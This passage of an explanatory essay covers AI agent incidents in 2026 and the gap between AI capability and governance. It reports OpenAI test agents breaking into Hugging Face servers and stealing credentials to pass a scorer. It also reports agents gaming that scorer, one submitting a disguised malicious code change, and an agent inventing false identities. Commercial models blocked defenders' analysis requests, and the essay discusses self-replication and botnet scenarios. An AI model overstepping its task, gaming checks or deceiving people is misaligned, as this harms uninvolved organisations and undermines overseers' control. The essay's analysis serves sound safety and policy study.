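Accounts of the agents' motive differ slightly. Hugging Face believes they wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to a summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also describes them as looking for answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30.

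These counts are rough because an AI model did the sorting and the investigators had little time to check it. The disagreement also matters less because, on either account, the agents attacked a company unrelated to their assignment because they thought it would help them pass a test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Telling the agents that Hugging Face was off limits would not have been enough, because they already had the information they needed to recognise the boundary. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some raised ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. One agent described the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but went on using the stolen credentials.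 Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

The investigation was independent but limited. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential details, though the investigators report that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model themselves. The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed that it sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably.

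### The damage and the discovery

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private collections of its software code. They also opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the agents tampered with its public models and datasets. Nobody was hurt, but the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, which is expensive and tedious.

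The damage could have been larger, because many companies download models from Hugging Face and an attacker with the same access might have tried to tamper with them. Most of what the agents could reach was of no use for their aims, and this limited the harm at least as much as any defence did.

Hugging Face detected the break-in with the help of its AI-based monitoring. When it asked commercial AI models to analyse the attackers' commands, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used an open-weight model instead. It did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

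OpenAI didn't know either. It received an alert about activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected this with Hugging Face the next day and announced it on 21 July. By then the attack had been over for a week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several earlier warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to agents taking the same test and decided there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had taken control of the service. It replaced the service, which erased the messages the agents had left there, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

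A day later the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's explanation is that during training in May, agents began leaving each other notes such as "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", and that the research model was in training at the time. Erasing the messages therefore did not remove what the model had learned. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the service.

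This bears on whether loss of control requires AGI. OpenAI had lost control in the weak sense that its agents, which were difficult to notice, did damage for days before anyone stopped them. There is much less evidence of loss of control in the stronger sense, because the agents were fairly easy to stop once noticed. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents wrote that they would wait for the service to come back, and another posted a note that the credentials no longer worked. Within hours of understanding the problem, OpenAI's responders removed the accounts that agents had created, and by 25 July the company had stopped running the research model altogether.

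### Other incidents

Hugging Face was one of several victims. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during hacking tests, according to Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that Anthropic had set the tests up wrongly, that the earliest case dated from April, and that a malicious software package made by Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Meta revealed a similar incident. Three developers with different models and staff had the same kind of accident within a few months, so the cause is unlikely to have been peculiar to OpenAI.

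In its own tests, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 agent runs, all of them in 10 of the runs. In one case, an agent invented false identities and tried to get a software developer to approve malicious code. The July agents, by contrast, mostly tried to deceive a program. Wijk and colleagues found that whenever these agents wrote about tampering with their own records, their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. But one of them also submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description.

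In AISI's test, 10 of 122 runs went wrong, or about 8%. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce around 800 cases. The rate may not apply to other tests, let alone to ordinary use, but a problem that looks rare in a small trial can still cause trouble for a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at once. METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

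OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking for both models in the July breach, because it was testing what the models could do. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use, the tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of what it had been. This result is preliminary and comes from the company that sells the product. If it holds up, customers have less to fear than the July breach suggests, and the danger is greatest inside the laboratories, where the newest models run with the fewest restrictions.

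People can also blame AI agents for things they didn't do. In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority. The Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports only ordinary explanations so far, such as a router installation at the aviation authority and a software bug at the bank. It also isn't misalignment when a pharmacist hands out the wrong dose after relying on a chatbot that misread a chart.

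### Bad alignment or bad security?

Many people who work on AI safety regard the incidents as a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. They expect the problem to grow, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for two decades. They argue that a more capable agent will find more shortcuts and be better at hiding them. In July the agents wrote down what they were doing and why, so investigators could read it afterwards. Future agents may not be so open. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

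Many security practitioners are less impressed. In their view, OpenAI ran thousands of skilled hacking programs on a poorly isolated network, ignored its own alarms and got the result one would expect. The security expert Bruce Schneier compares the breach with the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that escaped and spread across the early internet, and asks why nobody has charged OpenAI with a crime. The worm had no intelligence, which shows that software can get out of control without being misaligned in any interesting sense.

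Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, take a position between the two. In a September 2026 essay, they agree with the practitioners that this was mainly a security failure and argue that known methods would have prevented it. But they don't think the general problem is solved. AI control, which means restricting and monitoring an agent from outside, will have to improve as agents do. They would put additional money into control rather than alignment because they expect it to achieve more there.

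Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. But they maintain that the incidents support their view that AI risks grow gradually, because the agents were still far from causing serious harm, and incompetent at covering their tracks, when their behaviour became public.

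Cotra, Narayanan and Kapoor all accept that the July agents left plenty of evidence, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Narayanan and Kapoor think it shows that society gets warnings early enough to react. Cotra fears that the next group of agents will be good enough to leave no such warning. Who is right depends on whether the ability to conceal improves faster than the ability to detect, and one incident isn't enough evidence to tell.

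The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that AI companies deliberately trained their models in attack skills. The July agents' readiness to cheat would have mattered little to outsiders if the agents had been bad at hacking, so some of the responsibility lies with a business decision rather than an accident of training. But models also got better at hacking as they got better at programming in general, so a company that stopped training attack skills would probably slow the growth of this danger without ending it.

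The alignment and security explanations are compatible, since poor security explains how the agents got out and misalignment explains what they did next. The same agents would have cheated without harming anyone if the test environment had contained them, and even with a way out, they would not have broken in if they had respected the limits of their task. The practitioners are right that OpenAI could have prevented the July breach with better security, but that approach requires security to work every time against agents that are getting better at finding flaws. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will be enough.

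Soares's prediction that the problem will worsen is harder to assess, because there is no steady trend so far. Probing and cheating increased during the training that OpenAI examined. But in a later OpenAI test, Astra never tried to attack nearby systems, while the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol often did. OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Developers seem able to reduce this behaviour in one model without being sure that it won't return in the next.

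### Amodei's forecast of a botnet

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on the July breach. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet "with a persistent botnet", a network of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. He thinks this could cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and he used the scenario to argue that the industry should slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes the passage in full.

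The forecast describes what a swarm could be capable of between March and September 2027, but gives no probability that it will happen. It is too early to know whether the forecast is right, but one can examine what would have to be true for it to be right.

He assumes that agents will continue to improve quickly, which is plausible. By AISI's February estimate, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 2.4-fold in six months and almost sixfold in a year. But in July the agents controlled a few dozen servers at one company, and completing tasks six times as long would not by itself give them control of the internet. The forecast would come true only if the damage grew much faster than the ability, for example because each infected computer helped to infect others.

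It also assumes that the more capable agents will be about as misaligned as the July agents were. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his view that "a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage". The evidence from OpenAI's later models is mixed, as described above. The kind of misalignment matters too. Agents trying to pass a test have no obvious use for a billion household computers. They might still take over many machines for some other purpose, such as getting more computing power, but the July agents mostly ignored systems that didn't help with the test.

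Finally, the agents would have to escape again and hold on to what they had taken. Companies have tightened their security since July, and defenders would fight back. The internet consists of phones, routers, company servers and much else, running different software, so a single flaw would expose only some of it to attack. Security experts doubt that Amodei's scenario is feasible (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). Their doubts apply most strongly to the literal claim about the entire internet. A botnet covering a small part of it could still be extremely expensive if that part included hospitals or payment systems.

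Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, calls the 2026 incidents early warning shots. Hassabis thinks current systems can't yet do damage on the scale that may become possible in the coming years. He thinks major incidents could begin as early as 2027 if companies and governments don't improve their security. He and Amodei roughly agree on timing and differ mainly on scale. The 2026 incidents fit Hassabis's view better. They showed that agents can coordinate, attack strangers and go unnoticed for days, but the damage came nowhere near hundreds of billions of dollars.

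### Could agents keep themselves running?

Whether an AI-built botnet would be "persistent", the word used in Amodei's forecast, depends partly on where the agents that build and repair it can run. An ordinary botnet can run for years on simple malware, with no AI on the infected computers. But a frontier model needs powerful specialised chips, which most household computers lack. In July all the agents depended on OpenAI's machines, and most of the attack ended when a large share of their runs ended early on 12 July.

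To escape this dependence, a model would have to replicate itself, which means copying its own files to computers its developer doesn't control and running itself there. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) breaks this into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's files out of the developer's systems, getting the copy to run, and keeping it running for a long time. With ten attempts per task, the best model of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but in only 9 on the hardest versions. Models could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble passing the identity checks that some services require and setting up copies that would last.

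According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two models had succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests by the end of 2025, compared with less than 5% for models in 2023. AISI still thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had not seen a model try to replicate without being told to. The models of late 2026 are far better at hacking than those AISI tested, so one step in self-replication, copying files out of a protected system, has probably become easier.

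The other steps may not have changed as much. Renting enough specialised computers is expensive, and the bill and electricity use attract attention. Stolen accounts would help, as they have helped human criminals, until the owners noticed the charges. A swarm that could break into almost any network but couldn't pay for its own computers might do enormous damage in a week and then stop. Any botnet it left behind could keep running, but without the agents it would be ordinary malware, which defenders have long experience removing.

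## What is the gap between capability and governance, and is it the main danger?

Every new technology opens some gap between what it can do and what laws, institutions and defences are ready for, and most of these gaps do little harm. A gap becomes dangerous when people can already use the technology to do serious damage but the measures that would stop them are unfinished. Those who call the capability-governance gap the main danger think most of the serious harm AI does before AGI will happen while such gaps are open.

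### Four delays

Suppose an AI model becomes able to break into a kind of pump controller that thousands of waterworks use. Somebody has to notice this before anyone can respond. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, but they can miss some. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) warn in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that some abilities may be discovered only after release, when malicious people have the model too.

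The waterworks, the makers of the controllers and the government then have to agree on a response. Agreement is slow while the harm is still a forecast, because whoever would pay for the protection has a reason to doubt the forecast. If the response is a law, it takes longer still, because a legislature has to pass it, companies get time to comply, and a regulator has to hire people who understand pump controllers. Finally, the waterworks have to adapt their equipment, some of which they can't switch off without cutting off the water.

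These delays partly overlap, so adding them up overstates the total. A waterworks, for example, can take its controllers off the internet the day it hears of the problem, without waiting for a law. A slow legislature matters most where people won't protect themselves or others unless the law makes them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. The paper recommends adaptation alongside restrictions on AI models. Such restrictions become harder to maintain as more companies build advanced models, and they block useful applications as well as harmful ones.

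In 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* that safety and governance were already lagging behind capability. As a stopgap until regulation arrived, they wanted each large developer to publish if-then commitments, stating which safety measures it would take if its models showed particular dangerous abilities.

### Three older ideas

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits are built around it, and change has become slow and expensive.

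For open-weight models, acting too late is even worse than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. A carmaker can recall a car with bad brakes, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Acting too early has drawbacks too. If a government had banned chatbots in 2023 to keep beginners from making viruses, it would have banned models that could hardly help them do so, judging by the trial with 153 beginners two years later. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that one can easily reverse. On that principle, a developer should let a few trusted users try a new ability before publishing the model, because it can widen access later but can't take back a published model.

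The legal scholar Gary Marchant (2011) argued that technology is developing faster and faster while legislatures, regulators and courts are not speeding up, and some are slowing down. He called this the pacing problem. A faster legislature would solve Marchant's problem but not Collingridge's, because legislators might still not know what to forbid.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why a delay in governance could be disastrous. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Physics happens not to allow this, but nobody knew that beforehand. Some people would always be willing to use such a weapon, and even one in ten million of the world's eight billion people would be 800 people. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely,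 unless the world gets much better at preventing misuse and states get much better at cooperating.

Under Bostrom's hypothesis, the gap would be catastrophic if many people could get an ability that does enormous damage in one use and has no good defence. The hypothesis is conditional and doesn't imply that AI is such a technology. Pilz and colleagues think that some AI abilities might favour attackers in this way. Even a very good program for predicting how proteins behave may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker program. Hacking is probably different, because defenders can find and remove the same flaws that attackers can find.

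### The adaptation buffer

Dangerous abilities usually appear first in the models of the few companies that spend the most on computing. Pilz and colleagues explain how these abilities then spread. Better chips and training methods make a given model cheaper to train, and they also let developers train a better model on the same budget. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5, so the cost had halved about every six months. The leading companies benefit from the same improvements, so they usually stay ahead while everyone else reaches their earlier level.

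This leaves a period after a dangerous ability first appears at the frontier but before it is widely available, when few people have it. Pilz and colleagues call this a critical period, and the policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). During this time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare.

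Let D be the time that defenders need to prepare and B the length of the buffer, both counted from the day the ability first appears. The exposed period E, during which attackers have the ability and defenders aren't ready, is then

E = D − B, or zero if B is longer than D

The buffer has to cover all the delays, including the time before anyone notices a new ability. If a developer discovers an ability three months after its model acquired it, a four-month buffer leaves one month to prepare.

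Toner recommends lengthening the buffer by delaying the open release of the newest abilities. She also recommends forecasting new abilities so that defenders can start preparing sooner. If they start W months early, the exposed period shrinks to D − B − W. She opposes trying to keep dangerous models from spreading indefinitely. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until every large plot of land contained enough. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues similarly that controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously costly, and that they have been at least somewhat enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

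### How long the buffer lasts

If attackers had to train their own models, the buffer would last for years. According to Pilz and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If that cost halved every six months, someone with $1 million would have to wait more than three years to train an equivalent model. But attackers don't have to train anything, because companies such as the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) pay to train models and then publish the weights. The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier is therefore a better estimate of the buffer.

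Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a gap of four to seven months, based on 70 short tasks and AISI's simulated company networks. Epoch's own estimate for hacking, made in October 2026 with a newer model, is six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

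| What was tested | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | The best at each date since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Attacks on imitation networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking ability overall (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

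These numbers show no clear trend. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but Epoch's later figure is near the top of the new range. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, slightly less than the current four.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One likely reason is that models may have seen the answers to public tests in training. But private testers often use open-weight models through outside services that may make the models perform worse, which would exaggerate the gap. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

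The number of months by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones is a poor measure of the difference in their abilities. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June 2026, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, which had just improved sharply. AISI warns that its figure of four to seven months for the lag doesn't predict how soon an open-weight model would match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

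Low prices make the spread of open-weight models more serious. AISI estimates that one long attempt to attack a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek is the weakest of the three at this task, but an attacker who needs only one success could run about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### Has an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview?

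Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because it expected similar models to spread eventually and thought defenders needed a head start. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that models of the kind they had expected "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break in) by itself. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude.

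Anthropic competes with Zhipu and benefits if people regard unguarded models as dangerous. But Nathan Lambert, who defends open models, also thinks GLM-5.3 has reached the level of Mythos Preview (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). The claim is more believable because people with opposite interests agree on it.

Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 hasn't quite caught up in every respect. Epoch's estimate puts it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier, in early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once when the security company Irregular tested its ability to plan and carry out multi-step attacks. That is the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. In October, Casper told the Harvard Gazette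 that he expected an open-weight model to match Mythos's hacking ability by around Christmas, so he evidently thought none had yet.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of GLM-5.3's successes. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that the testers had planted in public software. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which made the planted change easier to spot. An attacker won't have that help with a company's private software, although most companies also run a lot of public software.

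Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, is another candidate. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it succeeded in a government test. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

Most likely, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits after four to five months, but none had clearly matched it at complete attacks on a network by the end of October. So for exploits, the buffer was about as long as the general lag would suggest. Defenders used the time, and participants in Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. That number doesn't show that defenders were ready in August, because a flaw remains useful to attackers until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

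### How long people stay exposed

The times in the left-hand column are invented, and the two buffers are the ends of AISI's range:

| Time defenders need (D) | Exposed period with a 4-month buffer | Exposed period with a 7-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 2 months | None |
| 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 18 months | 14 months | 11 months |

A longer buffer helps most when defenders are almost quick enough. Three extra months would fully protect an organisation that needs six months, but one that needs 18 would still be exposed for most of a year. A large bank may belong in the top row and a small waterworks in the bottom one, so a release that is harmless to the bank can endanger the waterworks. Policies that speed up the slowest defenders therefore help more than one would estimate from an average value of D.

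The model applies only to attackers who wait for an open-weight release, and many don't. The Chinese state-sponsored group of September 2025 used Claude after disguising its work as security testing, and other attackers have used stolen keys to access closed models. The buffer against these attackers is close to zero, but the developer can close their accounts, so they can't rely on keeping access for long.

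New abilities also keep arriving. If a dangerous one appears every six months and each leaves a waterworks exposed for eight months, the waterworks is never safe, even though it eventually deals with each threat. Toner considers a related possibility, that someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The buffer would then be zero for everyone. If no defence exists at all, as in Bostrom's example of the home-made bomb, D is infinite and any buffer only postpones the harm.

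The model applies least well to AI agents that misbehave on their own. Companies run their newest AI systems internally before anyone else can use them, so a misaligned agent can cause harm before outsiders know what it can do. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one of the two models involved was an unreleased research model. Toner excludes loss of control from her argument. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

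### What 18 months of lawmaking means

Suppose a government takes 18 months from noticing an ability to enforcing a law about it, which would be quick for a complicated subject. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every T months, then over a delay of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L ÷ T)

If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates for software work, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months. Agents that could complete one-hour tasks when officials began drafting a law could handle tasks of almost a day when it took effect. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI's February estimate for hacking, 4.7 months, gives a factor of 14, and its earlier estimate of eight months gives less than five.

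A 23-fold growth in task length doesn't make AI 23 times as dangerous, because the time a skilled person would need for a task has little to do with the damage it does. Someone with a leaked password can copy a hospital's patient records in minutes, while a program that does a month of bookkeeping without help threatens only bookkeepers' jobs. Once a model can complete a particular attack, such as AISI's simulated network attack, the ability to do longer tasks adds nothing to that attack. It also doesn't help attackers who are held back by something else, like the hackers in the factory example who didn't know the machinery.

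The calculation is better evidence for Marchant's worry that a law can be out of date on the day it takes effect. A rule that requires a person to check an agent's work every hour makes sense for agents that do one-hour jobs. It may be useless for agents that do a day's expert work in that hour, because nobody could read it all in time. A rule that holds a company responsible for any computer its agents break into stays useful for much longer, because it doesn't depend on how the agents work.

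### Is the gap the main danger?

The gap between capability and governance is dangerous only indirectly, because it affects how often misuse and misbehaving systems cause harm, and for how long. Calling it the main danger is therefore best understood as a claim that people could prevent most of the serious harm by taking known measures in time.

That is largely true of hacking. Nearly all the attacks of 2025 and 2026 used weaknesses that defenders know how to fix, and faster preparation would have prevented many of them. It may be true of trained biologists who use AI for dangerous research, since developers could check who their users are before giving them the most advanced capabilities. It is less true of propaganda, where the difficulty of finding an audience has so far protected people better than any law.

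Some of the delay also has nothing to do with AI. An organisation that still relies on passwords alone has failed to adopt a defence that is decades old, and criminals were exploiting this before they had AI agents. AI has made this neglect more harmful. This supports the view that slow defences are a serious danger, but not that governments could have avoided it by noticing AI's progress sooner.

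Three rival accounts say that the main danger is something else.

### If nobody knows how to make AI safe

People who worry most about misalignment can argue that the gap is a secondary problem. A law can require developers to do what they know how to do, such as monitoring agents or cutting off their internet access, but it can't require a method that nobody has invented. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2023 that if advanced autonomous AI were built then, nobody would know how to make it safe or how to test its safety properly, and that even if they did, governments would lack the institutions to enforce safe practices. If nobody learns how to make such AI safe, governments will fail even if they act in time.

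The best reply is that a law can also restrain development until someone finds a way to align AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that humanity should at least give itself the option of slowing down in case the evidence shows that it must, which the essay calls "building the brakes". On this view, unsolved alignment makes timely governance more important, because a government that cannot slow development has to rely on researchers solving alignment in time.

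This is only a partial answer, however. A delay doesn't solve alignment unless researchers use the time well, and nobody knows how much time they need. That time, D in the buffer model, could be very long. The restraint would also have to bind every developer near the frontier, including those in other countries.

The gap between capability and governance is probably a bigger problem than misalignment for agents like those of 2026, which better security could have contained. Misalignment may be the bigger problem for much more capable systems, but the evidence doesn't show when that would become true.

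### If companies neglect duties they already have

Another view is that the trouble in 2026 came from carelessness. In June, OpenAI let a test continue after its own staff had traced suspicious activity to it, and a lack of new laws doesn't explain that failure. In their essay on the incidents, Narayanan and Kapoor of AI as Normal Technology argue that existing risk-management norms would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and that AI companies operate with a "move fast and break things" attitude. If they are right, governments should start by enforcing ordinary duties of care, and talk of a capability-governance gap gives companies an excuse by suggesting that events moved too fast for everyone.

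That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's conduct in June and July. The neglect could also be seen as a sign of weak governance, since a regulator with the power to inspect might have stopped the tests. But if every failure to prevent harm counts as part of the gap, then calling the gap the main danger is true by definition and uninformative.

A better reply is that a duty of care is only as clear as people's idea of what a careful company does. Engineers have agreed standards for bridges, but no such standards existed in July for 1,200 agents that can message one another, so OpenAI could argue about what it should have done. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policymakers to clarify that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Negligence therefore better explains why the July breach happened, while the gap helps explain why nobody outside the company could have prevented it.

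Negligence also can't explain the spread of open-weight models. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 on purpose, and preventing the resulting harm requires changing the rules for such releases or helping the likely victims prepare.

### If society adopts AI slowly

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argued that new abilities take a long time to change the world. After a laboratory announces an invention, businesses have to build products around it and people have to change how they work. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. If this also holds for AI, a gap of a year or two between a model's release and a law governing it does little harm, because few people will be using the model's new abilities for anything important yet.

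This is a good argument about hospitals and banks, but attackers face fewer obstacles. A criminal needs no regulator's approval or staff training, and doesn't care much if his tool fails 95 times in 100. According to the FBI, attackers were using ARTEX by the month after its release. Slow adoption can also make matters worse by delaying defences. If waterworks adopt new security tools as slowly as factories adopted electric motors, D is very large while B remains a few months.

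Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their 2026 essay that most cybercriminals use surprisingly simple technology, and that turning a break-in into money is harder for them than breaking in. If so, more and better exploits would increase crime less than one might fear. But they no longer rely on slow diffusion for hacking. They write that agents might soon make widespread attacks possible, and that this calls for urgent action despite the uncertainty.

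The release of GLM-5.3 is the best available test of who is right. In early autumn, Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. He added that those who had predicted disaster had made a falsifiable claim. A wave of disclosures, known in the industry as "Black October", then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming platform GitLab. By 30 October Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive and turbulent period he now expects.

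A wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence, because defenders search for flaws with the same models as attackers and may have found the disclosed flaws first. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but he considers that industry a poor indicator because hackers have long robbed it. Two or three months is too short to refute either side, especially since attackers need time to turn exploits into working schemes. The disruption so far is greater than Lambert expected but much less than a disaster. How much worse it gets depends largely on whether software companies can fix the flaws, and users install the fixes, before attackers exploit the flaws.

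## Can software be repaired as fast as AI finds its flaws?

So far it can't, because AI has made flaws much quicker to find, but people still take weeks or months to write, test and install the repairs. The harm depends on how quickly attackers can turn a flaw into a break-in and how many machines never get the repair.

### From discovery to repair

Suppose a researcher finds that one odd request to a hotel's booking program makes it return every guest's records. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker misuse software. An honest researcher reports it privately to the program's maker. *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (PHP Foundation, 2026) calls such a report "a head start", because the maker learns of the flaw before anyone has exploited it.

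The maker checks the report, writes a patch (an update that removes the flaw) and tests that it doesn't break anything else. Until the patch is ready, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret under an agreement called an embargo. Then the maker publishes the patch, and the flaw appears in a public list under a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The hotel remains exposed until somebody there installs the patch.

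Once a patch is published, users need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. Attackers can find that flaw by comparing the old program with the new one, and AI helps them do this faster. A patch therefore protects the users who install it but puts the rest at greater risk.

The maker can't avoid the race by keeping quiet about a flaw, because someone else may find it too. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, have seen this happen several times with flaws that AI tools found, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). They now plan to publish fixes more often instead of saving them up.

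### One flaw against many

Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, so a model that is good at finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders. But an attacker needs only one flaw that still works, while a defender has to deal with all of them.

Suppose a company runs 200 programs, each with a 99% chance of being fully patched on a given day. The chance that all 200 are patched is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. An attacker who can check every program will find an opening on most days.

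A single flaw is rarely enough for an intruder, so the defender's position is better than it looks. If the intruder must then get past three more barriers, each independent of the others, with a 30% chance at each, he succeeds less than 3% of the time. Defenders can also search a program for flaws before anyone else has a copy, and one good patch repairs the flaw for every customer who installs it.

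The number of flaws also matters. If AI can find ten flaws in a program and the maker has fixed five, half of what an attacker finds will be useless to him. If AI can find a thousand, fixing five hardly affects him. OpenSSH's developers describe repeated discoveries of the same flaws, which is some evidence that AI can find only a few, at least where attackers and defenders use similar models.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

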